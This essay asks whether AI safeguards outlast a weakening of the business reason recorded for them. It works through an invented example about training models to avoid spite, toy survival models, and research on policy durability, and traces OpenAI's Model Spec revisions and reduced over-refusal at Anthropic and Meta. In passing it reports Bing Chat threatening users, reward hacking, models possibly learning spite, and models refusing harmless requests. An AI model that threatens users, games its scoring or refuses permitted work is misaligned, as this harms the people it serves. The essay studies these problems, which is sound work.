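# Do AI safeguards last when the product reason for them weakens?

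## Borrowed and open reasons for a safeguard

A safeguard is any rule, training step, test or commitment that an AI developer uses to try to prevent harm. For example, developers train chatbots to refuse some requests, keep certain methods out of training, test models before release and publish promises about what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. The people who argue for a safeguard and the people who approve it do not always want it for the same reason, and sometimes the company records only the approvers' reason. Years later, someone asking whether the safeguard is still worth keeping may have only that record to consult.

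Suppose a company trains its models partly by having them bargain against one another, and keeps whichever model comes out ahead. A researcher asks the company to stop rewarding models for beating their rivals and to score each one on what it gains for itself. She tells the product team that models trained to beat others may become hostile to customers, which would embarrass the company. Microsoft's Bing Chat did threaten its users for a short time, and the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing extreme suffering from AI, treats that episode as a puzzle worth explaining in its *Model Persona Research Agenda*. The team believes the researcher, makes the change, and writes "brand protection" beside it in the training log. She does care a little about the brand, but she mainly fears that, some years on, a far more powerful AI system will harm others as an end in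 itself.

The scene is invented, but the technical proposal comes from *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton. They define spite as a preference for frustrating others' preferences for its own sake, at least under some conditions. They argue that when only the top scorer survives selection, lowering the others' scores can work as well as raising one's own, so training may favour models that want to lower others' scores. Their remedies include absolute scoring, and they think some remedies may be "cheap and easy to persuade AI developers to implement". The danger is still a conjecture. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), its staff investigated whether training on constant-sum games, in which one player's gain is another's loss, makes models spiteful, but they had not yet published the work.

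"Brand protection" is a product rationale, meaning a reason drawn from the developer's business, such as user safety, reputation, legal exposure or sales. When this researcher gives it, it is also a borrowed rationale, meaning a true reason for the safeguard but not the one its advocates care about most. If she had told the company about her fear of spiteful AI, and the company had recorded that fear as a purpose of the change, the safeguard would have had an open rationale. Both steps are necessary, because an engineer who later reads the log won't find a reason that the researcher only published on a blog or mentioned at lunch.

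These labels overlap. A company lawyer who wants a rule because she expects lawsuits, and says so, gives a product rationale that is also an open one. Advocates can also borrow reasons from other safety researchers as easily as from marketing staff. The Center's interest in AI personas stems from worries about malicious AI, and it led the Center to work on inoculation prompting, a training method in which the prompt explicitly asks for an unwanted behaviour so that the model does not generalise it to ordinary prompts. Anthropic found the same method useful against reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its task is scored.

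### Suffering risks and the appeal of a familiar reason

The researcher's fear falls within a small field that studies s-risks, or suffering risks, which are risks of suffering on a far larger scale than any so far. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* distinguishes suffering that is a side effect of some huge project, suffering that a powerful agent inflicts on purpose, and suffering that arises in nature. Spiteful AI would be of the second kind. The guide's precedent is factory farming, which by 2020 killed about 70 billion land animals a year, though an s-risk would involve suffering on a much larger scale. The Center concedes that the worst s-risks look much less likely than human extinction. *S-risks*, Hilton's 2022 profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, makes the same guess and adds that the likelihood depends heavily on the definition. It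 considers at least some future suffering very likely, and says its scale could be very large, but considers outcomes worse than extinction very unlikely.

Stating this reason in full takes a long argument. The guide's version has three premises: that people ought to try to influence the long-term future and can do so predictably, that preventing intense suffering is among the top priorities for that future, and that the most effective way to prevent it is to focus on averting the worst plausible outcomes. A product manager can reject any of them. The Center also admits in its persona agenda that no specific path to catastrophe stands out as particularly likely, so even a sympathetic listener has no single scenario to check. An advocate for brand protection doesn't have to defend these premises or identify a path to catastrophe.

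The subject of s-risks also puts people off. *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* (Ajantaival, 2025) describes the aim as abstract, emotionally distant and endless, with perhaps nothing to show for it even when the work succeeds. It also says that many people associate the aim with a narrow set of ethical views. On effective altruism and AI safety forums, advocates have asked why so few people join them. *Why are we so complacent about AI hell* lists suggestions that the topic is too sad and that sad topics are out of fashion with the tech founders who fund think tanks. A commenter on *Why aren't more of us working to prevent AI hell* writes that fear keeps them away from it. These are impressions from a small community, and they concern altruists and donors, who may react differently from product managers. Still, 80,000 Hours thought in 2022 that fewer than 50 people worldwide worked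 explicitly on s-risks. An advocate at an AI company should probably expect that nobody who can approve a training change shares her main reason for wanting it.

Ajantaival advises looking for "common-ground proxies", goals that reduce s-risks and that other people already support, because it would be hard to pursue s-risk reduction in ways that seem to take resources from other problems. *Bridging the Gap* (2021), a policy paper on the split between researchers who worry about near-term AI harms and those who worry about distant ones, offers a more general version of this idea. It recommends that both camps back the same policies without settling why, and it borrows the model of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law. In such an agreement, parties who face an urgent practical problem and a disagreement that looks intractable decide what to do without resolving their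 reasons. Agreements of this kind helped to make the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible. One of the paper's AI examples is caution in publishing research, a norm that would serve both people worried about misinformation and crime and people who fear the open development of much more advanced systems.

According to the paper, policies of this kind should even stay relevant longer, because they don't depend on assumptions about AI progress that may become outdated. Political moods may also shift and make progress much harder, while gains secured early could have lasting benefits. On this view, it is better for a company to adopt a safeguard for the advocate's second-best reason than not to adopt it at all.

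### The case for putting the main reason on record

If nobody records a reason for a safeguard, people can't weigh it later. Two years after the training log entry, the company in the example has a filter that catches hostile replies before customers see them. An engineer notices that the old competitive scoring would produce a better negotiator. She looks up why the company gave it up, reads "brand protection" and reasonably concludes that the filter now does that job. But the filter does nothing about a disposition to harm that might come out when the model is bargaining with another company's system and no customer is reading. She could learn of that risk only from the researcher, whose fear was never recorded and who may have left by then.

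Some people who recommend common ground recognise this gap. Ajantaival warns that a proxy is never fully aligned with the actual goal and that one can over-optimise for it. *Bridging the Gap* describes agreements that skip the reasons as a stopgap and concedes that they may prove brittle, because the parties have not worked out the boundaries and cannot tell which future question will break the agreement. Borrowing looks worse than these agreements in one respect, because two research camps that make such a deal know that they differ, while a company that has heard only about its brand does not know that there is another reason to ask about.

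Keeping quiet about a reason can also do harm as soon as the company adopts the safeguard. The paper notes that a premature agreement on policy X may cut short the conversation that would have led both sides to prefer policy Y. If the company had heard about spite, it might have agreed to test its models for it, and Macé and colleagues want to see good tests of that kind developed. A test could detect spite from sources unrelated to scoring, such as training on the behaviour of vengeful humans. Advocates also can't persuade anyone with a reason they never voice, so borrowing does nothing to end the shortage of sympathetic decision-makers that was the main argument for it.

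It also isn't certain that the open reason repels people. *AI Doomers Should Raise Hell* argues the opposite, that pain captures attention in a way death cannot and that the fear of hell once strongly motivated elites. That is a guess about psychology, about as firm as the guess that the subject is too sad. The Center on Long-Term Risk makes the more measured point that most moral views agree severe suffering should be prevented, even if they rank other aims above it. A manager who doesn't give preventing it top priority may still accept it as a purpose, which is enough to justify a line in a training log.

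### Secondary, false and double reasons

A borrowed rationale has to be true. If the researcher had told the team that customers were already complaining of hostile replies when none had, anyone who checked could have discredited the reason for the safeguard. Brand protection, by contrast, was a good reason for the new scoring and weakened only once the filter was introduced.

An advocate who states both reasons is also not borrowing. The Center on Long-Term Risk did this in an overview of its research on conflict between AI systems. It said that more cooperative AI is valuable to everybody interested in shaping the long-run future, and that avoiding catastrophic conflict matters more clearly to people who give special weight to preventing suffering. If a developer recorded both reasons and one later lost its force, the other would still be on file.

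A comparison of how long safeguards last should count a safeguard with both reasons on record as having an open rationale, because counting it as borrowed would hide any difference between the two groups. False reasons need a separate category, because a company dropping a safeguard after a lie comes out isn't evidence about what happens when a true reason weakens.

### How safeguards end

A safeguard can disappear because someone decides to remove it, or it can lapse because nobody renews it, for instance in the next model. Which is more likely depends a good deal on the kind of safeguard.

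Rules about outputs, such as refusals and the content policies behind them, govern what a finished model will say or show. Developers tend to remove these rules by rewriting the policy. They face steady pressure to do so because users run into every over-refusal, meaning a refusal of a request the model could have answered without serious harm. A step in training, such as the scoring rule, is more likely to lapse because a team doesn't carry it over to the next model, a change customers don't see. A public commitment ends when the developer publishes a weaker version or doesn't take a promised action when it falls due. A test can resemble either a training step or a public commitment, since a company may run it privately or promise the public that it will run it.

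Recording the reason for a safeguard gives only limited protection against lapse. Someone planning to remove a safeguard has at least some cause to look up why it exists, but a safeguard can lapse without anyone looking. The recorded reason helps prevent a lapse only if it is kept where the people who build the next model will come across it.

The removal rate is the yearly rate at which safeguards still in force end, whether by removal or by lapse. At a steady rate *r*, a safeguard lasts 1/*r* years on average, so a reason that persuades the developer with probability *p* gives an expected *p*/*r* years of protection. In a made-up example, the borrowed reason succeeds six times in ten and the safeguard then ends at a rate of 0.3 a year, which gives two expected years. The open reason succeeds only three times in ten, but the safeguard then ends at a rate of 0.1, which gives three. If the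 open reason's rate were 0.2 instead, it would give one and a half years, and the borrowed reason would be the better choice. An advocate who knows only that her real reason is less likely to persuade the developer therefore doesn't yet know which reason to use.

Raw counts of dropped and surviving safeguards cannot show whether the recorded reason for a safeguard affects how long it lasts. Advocates borrow a product reason when one is available, so safeguards with borrowed reasons will often be the ones that companies find cheap and convenient anyway, which alone might make them last longer. An openly motivated safeguard may be dropped because it was expensive, or because its developer was short of money or behind its competitors. The comparison therefore has to be between safeguards of similar cost at similar developers.

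## How the recorded reason enters the decision to remove a safeguard

At the company with the bargaining models, a removal might go through five steps: someone notices a drawback of the safeguard, someone asks what it is for, they check the recorded reason, the safeguard's owner objects or stays quiet, and the change ships. Real decisions are messier, and people in a hurry skip steps, but the sequence helps show where the recorded reason can affect the decision.

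The safeguard's drawback comes up first, and it can often be measured. The engineer can show that absolute scoring produces a weaker negotiator. The benefit is harder to show, because when the safeguard works, customers don't receive threats and the model doesn't develop a wish to harm anyone, and no dashboard displays either of those. The recorded reason plays no part at this stage. If nobody had complained about the drawback, the safeguard might have stayed for years even with no recorded reason.

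If the recorded reason for the safeguard is "brand protection", the engineer can check whether it's still needed by counting the hostile replies that have reached customers since the company installed its filter. That count wouldn't settle whether the safeguard is still needed if the recorded reason is "reduces the chance that a later model will want to harm others". With that reason on record, she can't say that something else already serves the purpose, which helps protect the safeguard. But an impatient manager may decide that a purpose nobody can measure isn't worth a weaker negotiator.

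The wording of the recorded reason also affects whom an engineer asks before removing the safeguard. If the reason is about the brand, she will probably write to someone in marketing or customer support, who has no cause to object while the filter works. If it is about spite in the model, she is more likely to write to whoever studies the dispositions of the company's models, and that person may tell her that the filter doesn't address the concern. This could matter more than how persuasive the written reason is, because an engineer can dismiss a line in a log more easily than an objection from a colleague who understands it.

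After the change ships, the company watches the same measure it checked beforehand. Complaints about hostile replies stay flat, so the removal looks like a success and nobody thinks of reversing it. But customer complaints are a poor way to detect whether the new training has made the model spiteful.

### A rule for keeping or removing

A simple rule can stand in for the decision at the centre of this sequence. It is an invented illustration, and its units are arbitrary. The developer keeps the safeguard as long as

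B + wS + R ≥ C

B is the safeguard's benefit to the product, and S is the value of the advocates' own purpose. The weight w is how much the developer cares about that purpose, and is zero if nobody recorded it. R is the burden of removing the safeguard, including engineering work and any damage to the company's reputation. C is the burden of running the safeguard, including any product quality the company gives up.

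Let S be 3 and R be 0.5. At first the product benefit is 5 and the running cost is 4, so the developer keeps the safeguard whatever it thinks of the advocates' purpose. Then either the product benefit falls to 2, as it might when the company installs a filter, or the benefit stays at 5 and the running cost doubles to 8. The table gives the left-hand side of the rule in each case.

| Weight w | At the start (B = 5, C = 4) | Benefit falls (B = 2, C = 4) | Cost rises (B = 5, C = 8) |
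|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5, kept | 2.5, removed | 5.5, removed |
| 0.3 | 6.4, kept | 3.4, removed | 6.4, removed |
| 0.5 | 7.0, kept | 4.0, just kept | 7.0, removed |

At a weight of 0.3, the developer takes the recorded reason somewhat seriously but still removes the safeguard. It does so once the product benefit, B, drops below 2.6, rather than below 3.5 as it would with no recorded reason. The record changes the outcome only when B ends up between those two figures.

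When the cost rises instead, the safeguard is removed at all three weights, and it would stay only if the weight were above about 0.83. So if most safeguards end because they became expensive, recorded reasons will look useless even if they help when a product reason weakens. Testing whether the record matters requires cases where the product benefit fell and the running cost stayed roughly the same.

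The rule leaves out a good deal. The weight isn't necessarily zero when a log entry omits the purpose, since the researcher may still work there and remind people of it. The weight could also be negative. A manager who sees s-risks as a faction's hobby might judge a safeguard more harshly after learning where it came from, and the open record would then lead to its earlier removal. S can change as well. If experiments showed that competitive scoring doesn't make models spiteful, S would drop towards zero and the company would be right to go back to the old scoring, at least with respect to this worry. An open record makes that kind of removal easier, and the safeguard's advocates shouldn't regret that.

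### Research on durable laws

Political science research on why some laws survive and others don't can help test the rule. Political scientists disagree about how durable policies are. *The Quest for Durability*, the opening chapter of a book on European climate policy called *Durable by Design?*, cites Kaufman's 1976 claim that all public policies eventually become immortal, because groups that support a policy form around it after it passes. Pierson's 1994 work likewise implied that governments seldom dismantle welfare policies. But Canada, Australia, the United States, Spain and Germany have all cut back climate measures.

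The chapter relates the difference to who gains and who loses. Pensioners and other welfare recipients get a concentrated benefit, so they have strong reason to defend it. A climate regulation often imposes concentrated costs on particular firms for benefits that are distant and spread thinly, so it tends to create opponents. By that standard, most AI safeguards look more like climate rules than pensions. The product team notices the scoring rule's drawback every time its negotiator loses. The people whom a spiteful system might harm years later, some of whom may not have been born yet, have no representative in the meeting.

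In an interview with the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, the political scientist Eric Patashnik said that durable policies build coalitions of people with a stake in them, encourage consumers or firms to make investments that are hard to reverse, and weaken and divide their opponents. Later politicians then find it difficult or unattractive to change course, even if they have different preferences. This account doesn't require those politicians to share the original reason for the law, or even to know it. In terms of the rule, B and R keep laws in place, and w may hardly matter.

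That is a serious challenge to the idea that recording the reason matters much. It also reveals a fault in the rule, which treats R as fixed. Suppose R starts at 0.5 and grows by 0.25 a year as other teams build tools that depend on absolute scores. After six years R is 2. The product benefit can then fall from 5 to 2 and the developer will still keep the safeguard with no recorded purpose, because 2 + 0 + 2 equals the running cost of 4. Six years of growing dependence has the same effect here as a weight of 0.5. A borrowed reason that gets a safeguard adopted early might therefore give it time to become hard to remove.

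It is unclear how often this would happen. Patashnik and Zelizer describe the capacity of policies to remake politics as "contingent, conditional, and contested". A training setting that one team uses may never gain dependants. It may instead gain opponents, such as engineers whose models keep scoring lower on benchmarks because of it, and then the burden of keeping the setting grows as fast as R or faster.

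During COVID, US policymakers introduced emergency rental assistance, a larger child tax credit and a pause on student loan payments. According to the Roosevelt Institute's *What We've Learned about Policy Feedback* (2023), many supporters believed that the benefits would naturally lead to extensions or similar policies later, and they were mostly wrong. The measures expired. They slightly resemble a safeguard with a borrowed rationale, since an emergency justified measures that some supporters hoped would outlive it. The comparison is weak, though, because the supporters' hopes were hardly a secret and the measures cost a lot of money, so their expiry can't show that leaving a purpose off the record ends a policy.

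*The Quest for Durability* also discusses a kind of failure that the rule doesn't cover. A policy can stay in force but gradually stop working as the world changes, which political scientists call drift. The standard example is welfare payments that don't keep up with inflation. The company's scoring rule would drift if it still applied to bargaining games but a new stage of training rewarded models for beating one another at something else. A recorded purpose could help more here than in an argument about removal, because an engineer who knows that the scoring rule exists to prevent spite has some reason to check the new stage too, whereas one who has read only "brand protection" does not.

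### Adoption now against survival later

The analysis so far assumes that the developer has already adopted the safeguard. To include adoption, suppose, with new made-up numbers, that a borrowed reason gets the safeguard adopted with probability 0.6, and the safeguard then ends at a rate of 0.3 a year. An open reason gets it adopted with probability 0.2, and it then ends at a rate of 0.1 a year. The expected protection is two years in both cases, so the choice depends on when the protection is needed.

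The chance that the safeguard is in force *t* years from now is *p* × e^(−*rt*), where *p* is again the probability of adoption and *r* is the removal rate (not the removal cost R). At year 2, this chance is about 0.33 for the borrowed reason and 0.16 for the open one. At year 10, it is about 0.03 for the borrowed reason and 0.07 for the open one. The open reason gives the higher chance after ln(3)/0.2, or about 5.5, years.

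The researcher should give the borrowed reason if the company will train the model she fears within the next few years. The open reason is better if that model is a decade away, though it gives only a 7 per cent chance of protection. She probably doesn't know the date. If she thinks it equally likely to fall at any time in the next ten years, the average chance of protection is about 19 per cent with the borrowed reason and 13 per cent with the open one. On these numbers, she should give the open reason only if she is fairly confident that the danger is far off.

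The crossing point depends heavily on the inputs. It equals ln(*p*₁/*p*₂) divided by the difference between the two removal rates. If the open reason led to adoption with probability 0.4, the curves would cross after about two years. If the borrowed safeguard were removed at a rate of 0.15 instead of 0.3, they would cross only after about 22 years, when very few safeguards of either kind would remain.

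The researcher could also give both reasons and have the company record both. Suppose the company then adopts the safeguard with probability 0.4 and removes it only when both reasons have failed. If the reasons fail independently, at rates of 0.3 and 0.1 per year, the chance that both have failed by year *t* is (1 − e^(−0.3*t*)) × (1 − e^(−0.1*t*)). At year 10 that is about 0.60, so an adopted safeguard has about a 0.40 chance of surviving, and the chance that the safeguard is both adopted and still in place is about 0.16.

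| Recorded reason | Year 0 | Year 2 | Year 5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed only | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Open only | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Both | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.16 |

Recording both reasons does better than recording the borrowed reason alone after about a year and a half, and better than recording the open reason alone throughout. The weak point in this comparison is the probability of adoption, because the open reason is unfamiliar and mentioning it might make the borrowed reason less persuasive. At year 10, recording both does worse than the open reason alone only if its probability of adoption is below about 0.18, less than a third of the borrowed reason's probability alone. The margin is smaller for an advocate who cares only about year 2, when recording both does worse than the borrowed reason alone if its probability of adoption is below about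 0.36.

Assuming that the two reasons fail independently is generous, because a company that runs short of money may drop a safeguard whatever its log contains, as in the case where the running cost doubled. Suppose instead that cost shocks end any safeguard at a rate of 0.1 a year, the open reason never weakens, and the product reason fails at a further 0.2 a year. The borrowed and open safeguards then have the same removal rates as before. The safeguard with both reasons lasts only as long as the open one, so the second reason helps only by getting the safeguard adopted more often. The chance that the safeguard with both reasons is in force at year 10 is still about 0.15.

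### How much an unfamiliar reason lowers uptake

The low adoption figure for the open reason depends on the claim that unfamiliar reasons persuade fewer people, which advocates often make and seldom test. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, tested something close to this claim in a randomised, pre-registered trial. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post by a tech founder on the forum LessWrong, reports the results and argues that campaigners should lead with more familiar harms. The Lab had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI and measured how willing they were to act. On its index, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harms to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants also signed a real petition for AI regulation, so the trial measured some behaviour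 as well as intentions.

The order is what a cautious advocate would expect, but a petition is very different from a training log. The Lab tested members of the public, who may differ from developers in almost every relevant respect, and it asked about extinction, not extreme suffering. Its scores aren't probabilities either, so 14 against 58 doesn't mean that one reason succeeds a quarter as often as the other. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the trial, but a product manager can approve a change in scoring without being angry, as long as she thinks the reason justifies a modest downside. The Lab had cautioned in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal on Manifund, that messages which work in controlled settings may not lead to real-world mobilisation. Applying them to a meeting inside a company is a further extrapolation.

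The explanations for extinction's low score only partly apply here. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach and colleagues, 2025), as summarised in the LessWrong post, identifies three psychological barriers. People push away thoughts of their own death. They are used to gradual change and discount warnings of very rapid change. And a story in which everyone dies leaves nobody to rescue. The second barrier is presumably lower among people who build AI systems. The third doesn't apply to suffering in the same way, since suffering leaves victims to rescue. Those victims are remote, however, and the Lab found that people act more readily on harms that are happening now.

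Decision-makers may also respond differently from the public. According to the same post, the three-person team of the campaign group ControlAI used the extinction argument to persuade more than a hundred parliamentarians from several parties to back AI safety measures publicly. A politician gives up less by backing such measures than a company does by accepting a weaker product, so the example applies only loosely to companies. But it suggests that a reason can poll badly with the public and still persuade people whose job is to consider it.

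Public opinion may also have moved since March. LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reported that almost one in four Britons told the pollster Opinium in September 2026 that they had stopped using AI, or were using it less, because of warnings that it could one day threaten humanity. People are not very reliable about why they changed a habit, but if the figure is even roughly right, fear of catastrophe has become a product reason, and a safeguard against catastrophe adds something to B. That benefit could disappear quickly. In a Seismic Foundation survey of five countries, cited in the LessWrong post, concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 per cent in two years.

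Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, which the post also describes, may be the most useful evidence for an advocate thinking of giving both reasons. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms. If managers react the same way, mentioning the second reason shouldn't weaken the first, and the adoption figure of 0.4 for a double record may be too pessimistic. But the experiments measured worry, and a manager might accept both concerns and still question the judgement of the person who raised the stranger one.

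The post also gives grounds for doubting the example's other assumption, that safeguards with familiar reasons end sooner. It attributes the survival of Britain's Online Safety Act under sustained attack to child safety, a cause with broad public support. If a borrowed reason had that sort of support and the safeguard ended at a rate of only 0.1 a year, it would be three times as likely as the open one to be in force at every date. Brand protection has no such public support. Borrowed reasons therefore vary too much to be given a single removal rate, and an advocate should ask who would defend the particular reason she plans to borrow.

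### Developers who already care

Even if real removal rates showed that openly motivated safeguards last longer, the recorded reason might not be the cause. A developer that accepts "this may prevent extreme suffering" as grounds for a change in training probably has leaders who already cared about suffering, and they would have been slow to remove the safeguard whatever reason was in the log. This is a selection problem, because the reason influences which developers end up in each group.

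A hypothetical example shows how large the effect could be. Half the developers are committed and half are indifferent. Committed developers drop safeguards at a rate of 0.1 a year and indifferent ones at 0.3, whatever the recorded reason. Both kinds accept borrowed reasons equally often, but only the committed ones accept open reasons. After five years, about 61 per cent of the openly motivated safeguards are still in force, against about 41 per cent of the borrowed ones. Among committed developers, the two survival rates are identical, but anyone comparing the groups as a whole would conclude that candour protects safeguards.

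The same mixture can make old safeguards look safer than they are. Among the borrowed safeguards in this example, the average removal rate falls from 0.2 a year to about 0.12 by the tenth year because the indifferent developers have dropped most of theirs by then, even though no individual safeguard has become harder to remove. In the Niskanen Center interview, Patashnik's interviewer remarks that many programmes are vulnerable in the first years after enactment. Some programmes may gain supporters as they age, as the research on durable laws predicts, but part of the pattern could come from weak programmes ending early and leaving the strong ones to be counted.

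*The Quest for Durability* criticises earlier research for often picking the most durable or successful policies and tracing them back to their origins, which revealed too little about the "non-cases", policies popular enough to pass but not to last. Research on AI safeguards may have the opposite bias, towards safeguards that were removed, because the news covers conspicuous removals but not safeguards that quietly survive. A better study would list safeguards when developers adopt them and follow every one, including obscure training steps that lapse without an announcement.

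Comparing safeguards within a single developer would remove some of the problem, because the same leaders decide about both groups. Some would remain, because advocates choose which reason to give and are likely to be frank with managers who seem sympathetic. A change of leadership would be more informative. If committed leaders leave and their successors drop the openly motivated safeguards as fast as the rest, the old leaders' commitment had probably kept those safeguards in force. If the openly motivated safeguards last longer under people who never shared the original concern, and the two groups cost about the same to run, the recorded reason is a much more plausible explanation.

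## Refusals justified by user safety and reputation, and their reduction in 2025

OpenAI almost allows a comparison within a single developer. It publishes rules for how its models should behave, called the Model Spec, and has rewritten them several times since 2024. The rules cover honesty, tone and conflicting instructions as well as refusals, and OpenAI gives reasons for some of them.

OpenAI's guidelines for its models have included a product reason since the first draft. That draft, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024), gave the assistant three objectives: to help users and the developers who build on its models, to benefit humanity, and to "reflect well on OpenAI" by respecting social norms and the law. In the February 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) turned the third objective into a goal for the company, to maintain its "license to operate" by protecting it from legal and reputational harm. The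 October version (OpenAI, 2025) kept that goal word for word. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published in March, still listed it as one of three goals. The summary of the August 2026 update in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mentions no change to the goals.

| Date | OpenAI's own standing | Grounds for refusing |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | The assistant should "reflect well on OpenAI" | Key rules, with no claim to be exhaustive |
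| February 2025 | OpenAI should keep its "license to operate" | A list intended to cover every reason |
| October 2025 | Same wording | "Red-line principles" added; "safe completion" named as an alternative to refusal |
| March 2026 | Still one of three goals | Rules that could limit intellectual freedom only where OpenAI thinks them necessary |
| August 2026 | No change announced | Clearer guidance on how models relate to teenagers |

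The licence to operate is a product reason that OpenAI has stated publicly. Some employees may have used it to win a refusal they wanted for another reason, but nobody could tell that from the Spec. The Spec's successive versions are evidence on the narrower question of how refusals fare once a product reason for them weakens.

### The change of 12 February 2025

The February 2025 version of the Model Spec was a major rewrite. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI embraced "intellectual freedom", the idea that people should be able to explore, debate and create with AI without arbitrary restrictions. The company said the model could discuss any idea as long as it wasn't causing significant harm to the user or others.

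In one of the Spec's examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The assistant should write one, and OpenAI counts it as a violation to open with ethical questions about tobacco. OpenAI also counts it as a violation to refuse to give out a mayor's office number, list estate agents in a Texas city, or mock a short, balding professor who asks to be mocked.

OpenAI also narrowed some rules. In 2024, the assistant was not supposed to "promote, facilitate, or engage in" illegal activity. Under the new rule, it was only barred from engaging in illegal activity itself, which included producing illegal content. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the rewrite by the blogger thezvi, highlights this change and a loosening of the rules on "not safe for work" content.

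The old reason for many of these refusals was probably propriety. The 2024 rule on not-safe-for-work content, for instance, was based on what would be appropriate in a professional setting. Several things weakened that reason. OpenAI cited feedback on the first version of the Spec, and said that pilot studies, in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules, had informed some of the changes. OpenAI also remarks in the Spec that developers who impose overly restrictive rules on their users will do worse in an open market. That remark is about OpenAI's customers, but OpenAI probably thinks the same is true of itself.

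Politics may have contributed. OpenAI's rewrite came about three weeks after Donald Trump returned to the presidency, when some of his allies were accusing AI companies of censorship. An OpenAI spokesperson told TechCrunch that the company was not trying to appease the new administration. Outsiders can't check that, but the first draft had already told the assistant to keep refusals to a sentence and never to preach, so the company had disliked heavy-handed refusals for some time.

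The reputational goal stayed in the Spec while refusals that it might once have justified were removed. A chatbot that lectures people about tobacco can embarrass its maker as much as one that offends them. In the rule for keeping or removing a safeguard, the product benefit B can therefore fall below zero, and the original reason for the safeguard then becomes a reason to drop it. An advocate who justifies a safeguard as "brand protection" risks losing it this way even if the company never stops caring about its brand.

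OpenAI kept many of its restrictions and gave reasons for some of them. The assistant still had to refuse detailed steps for making weapons that could kill many people, because of the scale of the possible harm. OpenAI widened this rule, which in 2024 covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, to include steps for illicit activities that could hurt people or property. The assistant could not give even a historian a precise methamphetamine recipe.

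It also barred the assistant from helping to manipulate the political views of specific people or groups, and said it was being cautious because its models were getting better at persuasion. That reason concerns what later models may do, which suggests that a company will sometimes cite a concern about future systems to justify a refusal. In the same passage, though, OpenAI said it was looking for ways to let models engage with more political content.

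OpenAI narrowed one permission in 2025. Under the 2024 version, the assistant was never to refuse to translate, summarise or otherwise transform text that the user had supplied. The 2025 version allowed only limited requests of this kind and forbade the assistant to add dangerous details. OpenAI's stated reason for keeping the permission was that a translation gives a user who already has the text little additional ability to do harm.

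### A complete list of reasons

In 2024 OpenAI presented its rules as the key ones that followed from its objectives, and *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) also described the approach as not exhaustive. Someone could still defend a refusal that no rule mentioned by arguing that it reflected well on the company.

OpenAI ruled out that argument in the February version by telling the assistant never to refuse a request unless the "chain of command" required it. The chain of command ranks OpenAI's rules above a developer's instructions, and a developer's instructions above a user's. OpenAI intended one section, "Stay in bounds", to cover every reason its models should refuse, so a refusal that the section doesn't support is a mistake even if there is a good reason for it.

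Suppose the researcher in the bargaining example had also persuaded her company to have its chatbot refuse to play a vindictive negotiator who enjoys a rival's losses. She told the product team that screenshots of the role-play would look bad, but her main fear was that a model trained to play the part well might carry some of it into real negotiations. The company then adopts a list like OpenAI's, with entries for dangerous information, privacy and hatred of protected groups. When a user complains about the refusal, an engineer finds no entry that covers it and files the refusal as a bug.

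Nobody at the company has considered the researcher's reason and rejected it, and the engineer hasn't had to ask whether bad screenshots still matter. If the researcher is still there and hears about the bug report, she can propose a new entry. But she would need approval for a new restriction, whereas a month earlier she would have been defending an existing one.

A list like this can grow. OpenAI described its own list as comprehensive "currently", and has since added to the Spec. It says that anyone at the company can propose a change, and that a broad group from research, product, safety, legal and other teams approves the final text. OpenAI also said in March 2026 that the Spec omits some internal policy distinctions, so a reason missing from the public document may still be recorded internally.

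The list also matters much less for training steps. OpenAI uses the Spec to describe the behaviour it wants and tries to leave out details such as the exact training recipe. The absolute scoring rule in the bargaining example would not appear in such a document, so its absence would not count against the rule.

The February rewrite also made restrictions easier to change. As thezvi pointed out, OpenAI had moved its fixed rules inside the chain of command, so whoever held authority at the top level could alter the rules below it. In September 2025 OpenAI added a "root" level above its own system messages, which are instructions it can insert into a conversation. OpenAI now has to revise the Spec or the detailed policies under it to lift a root-level rule, which makes these rules somewhat harder to remove, whatever the reason for them.

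### Unnecessary refusals at Anthropic and Meta

Other developers reduced refusals in the same months and reported the size of the reduction. To measure over-refusal, researchers collect prompts that sound dangerous but aren't, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer, and count how many a model declines. XSTest, a 2023 test set by Röttger and colleagues, has 250 of these safe prompts. It also has 200 unsafe ones, because otherwise a model that answered everything would get a perfect score.

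Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and announced that the model made 45 per cent fewer unnecessary refusals than its predecessor. In the mode where the model reasons at length before answering, the reduction was 31 per cent. Because these figures are relative, a 45 per cent reduction could mean a fall from 20 refusals in a hundred to 11, which users would notice, or from 2 to 1.1, which they would not.

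Anthropic had justified refusals by user and public safety, but applied that reason too broadly. In March 2024, the company conceded that earlier Claude models often refused requests because they failed to understand the context. Better training weakened the case for those refusals, since Anthropic could now say that the model made finer distinctions between harmful and benign requests. Anthropic kept the refusals of requests it judged harmful, for the same safety reason.

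Meta's change had more to do with politics. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it reported that the models refused fewer than 2 per cent of prompts on debated political and social topics, down from 7 per cent for Llama 3.3. It also reported that, on a set of debated questions, the models refused one side of an issue while answering the other less than 1 per cent of the time.

Meta said it made the change to address bias, writing that leading language models had historically leaned left on contested topics and that it wanted Llama to be able to articulate both sides. The earlier refusals were presumably meant to avoid controversy, although Meta didn't say so explicitly. Competition may also have mattered, because Meta compared Llama 4's political lean with that of Grok, a rival model from Elon Musk's xAI. Meta continued to offer separate filters for harmful inputs and outputs, which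 developers could adapt to their own applications.

### Safe completions

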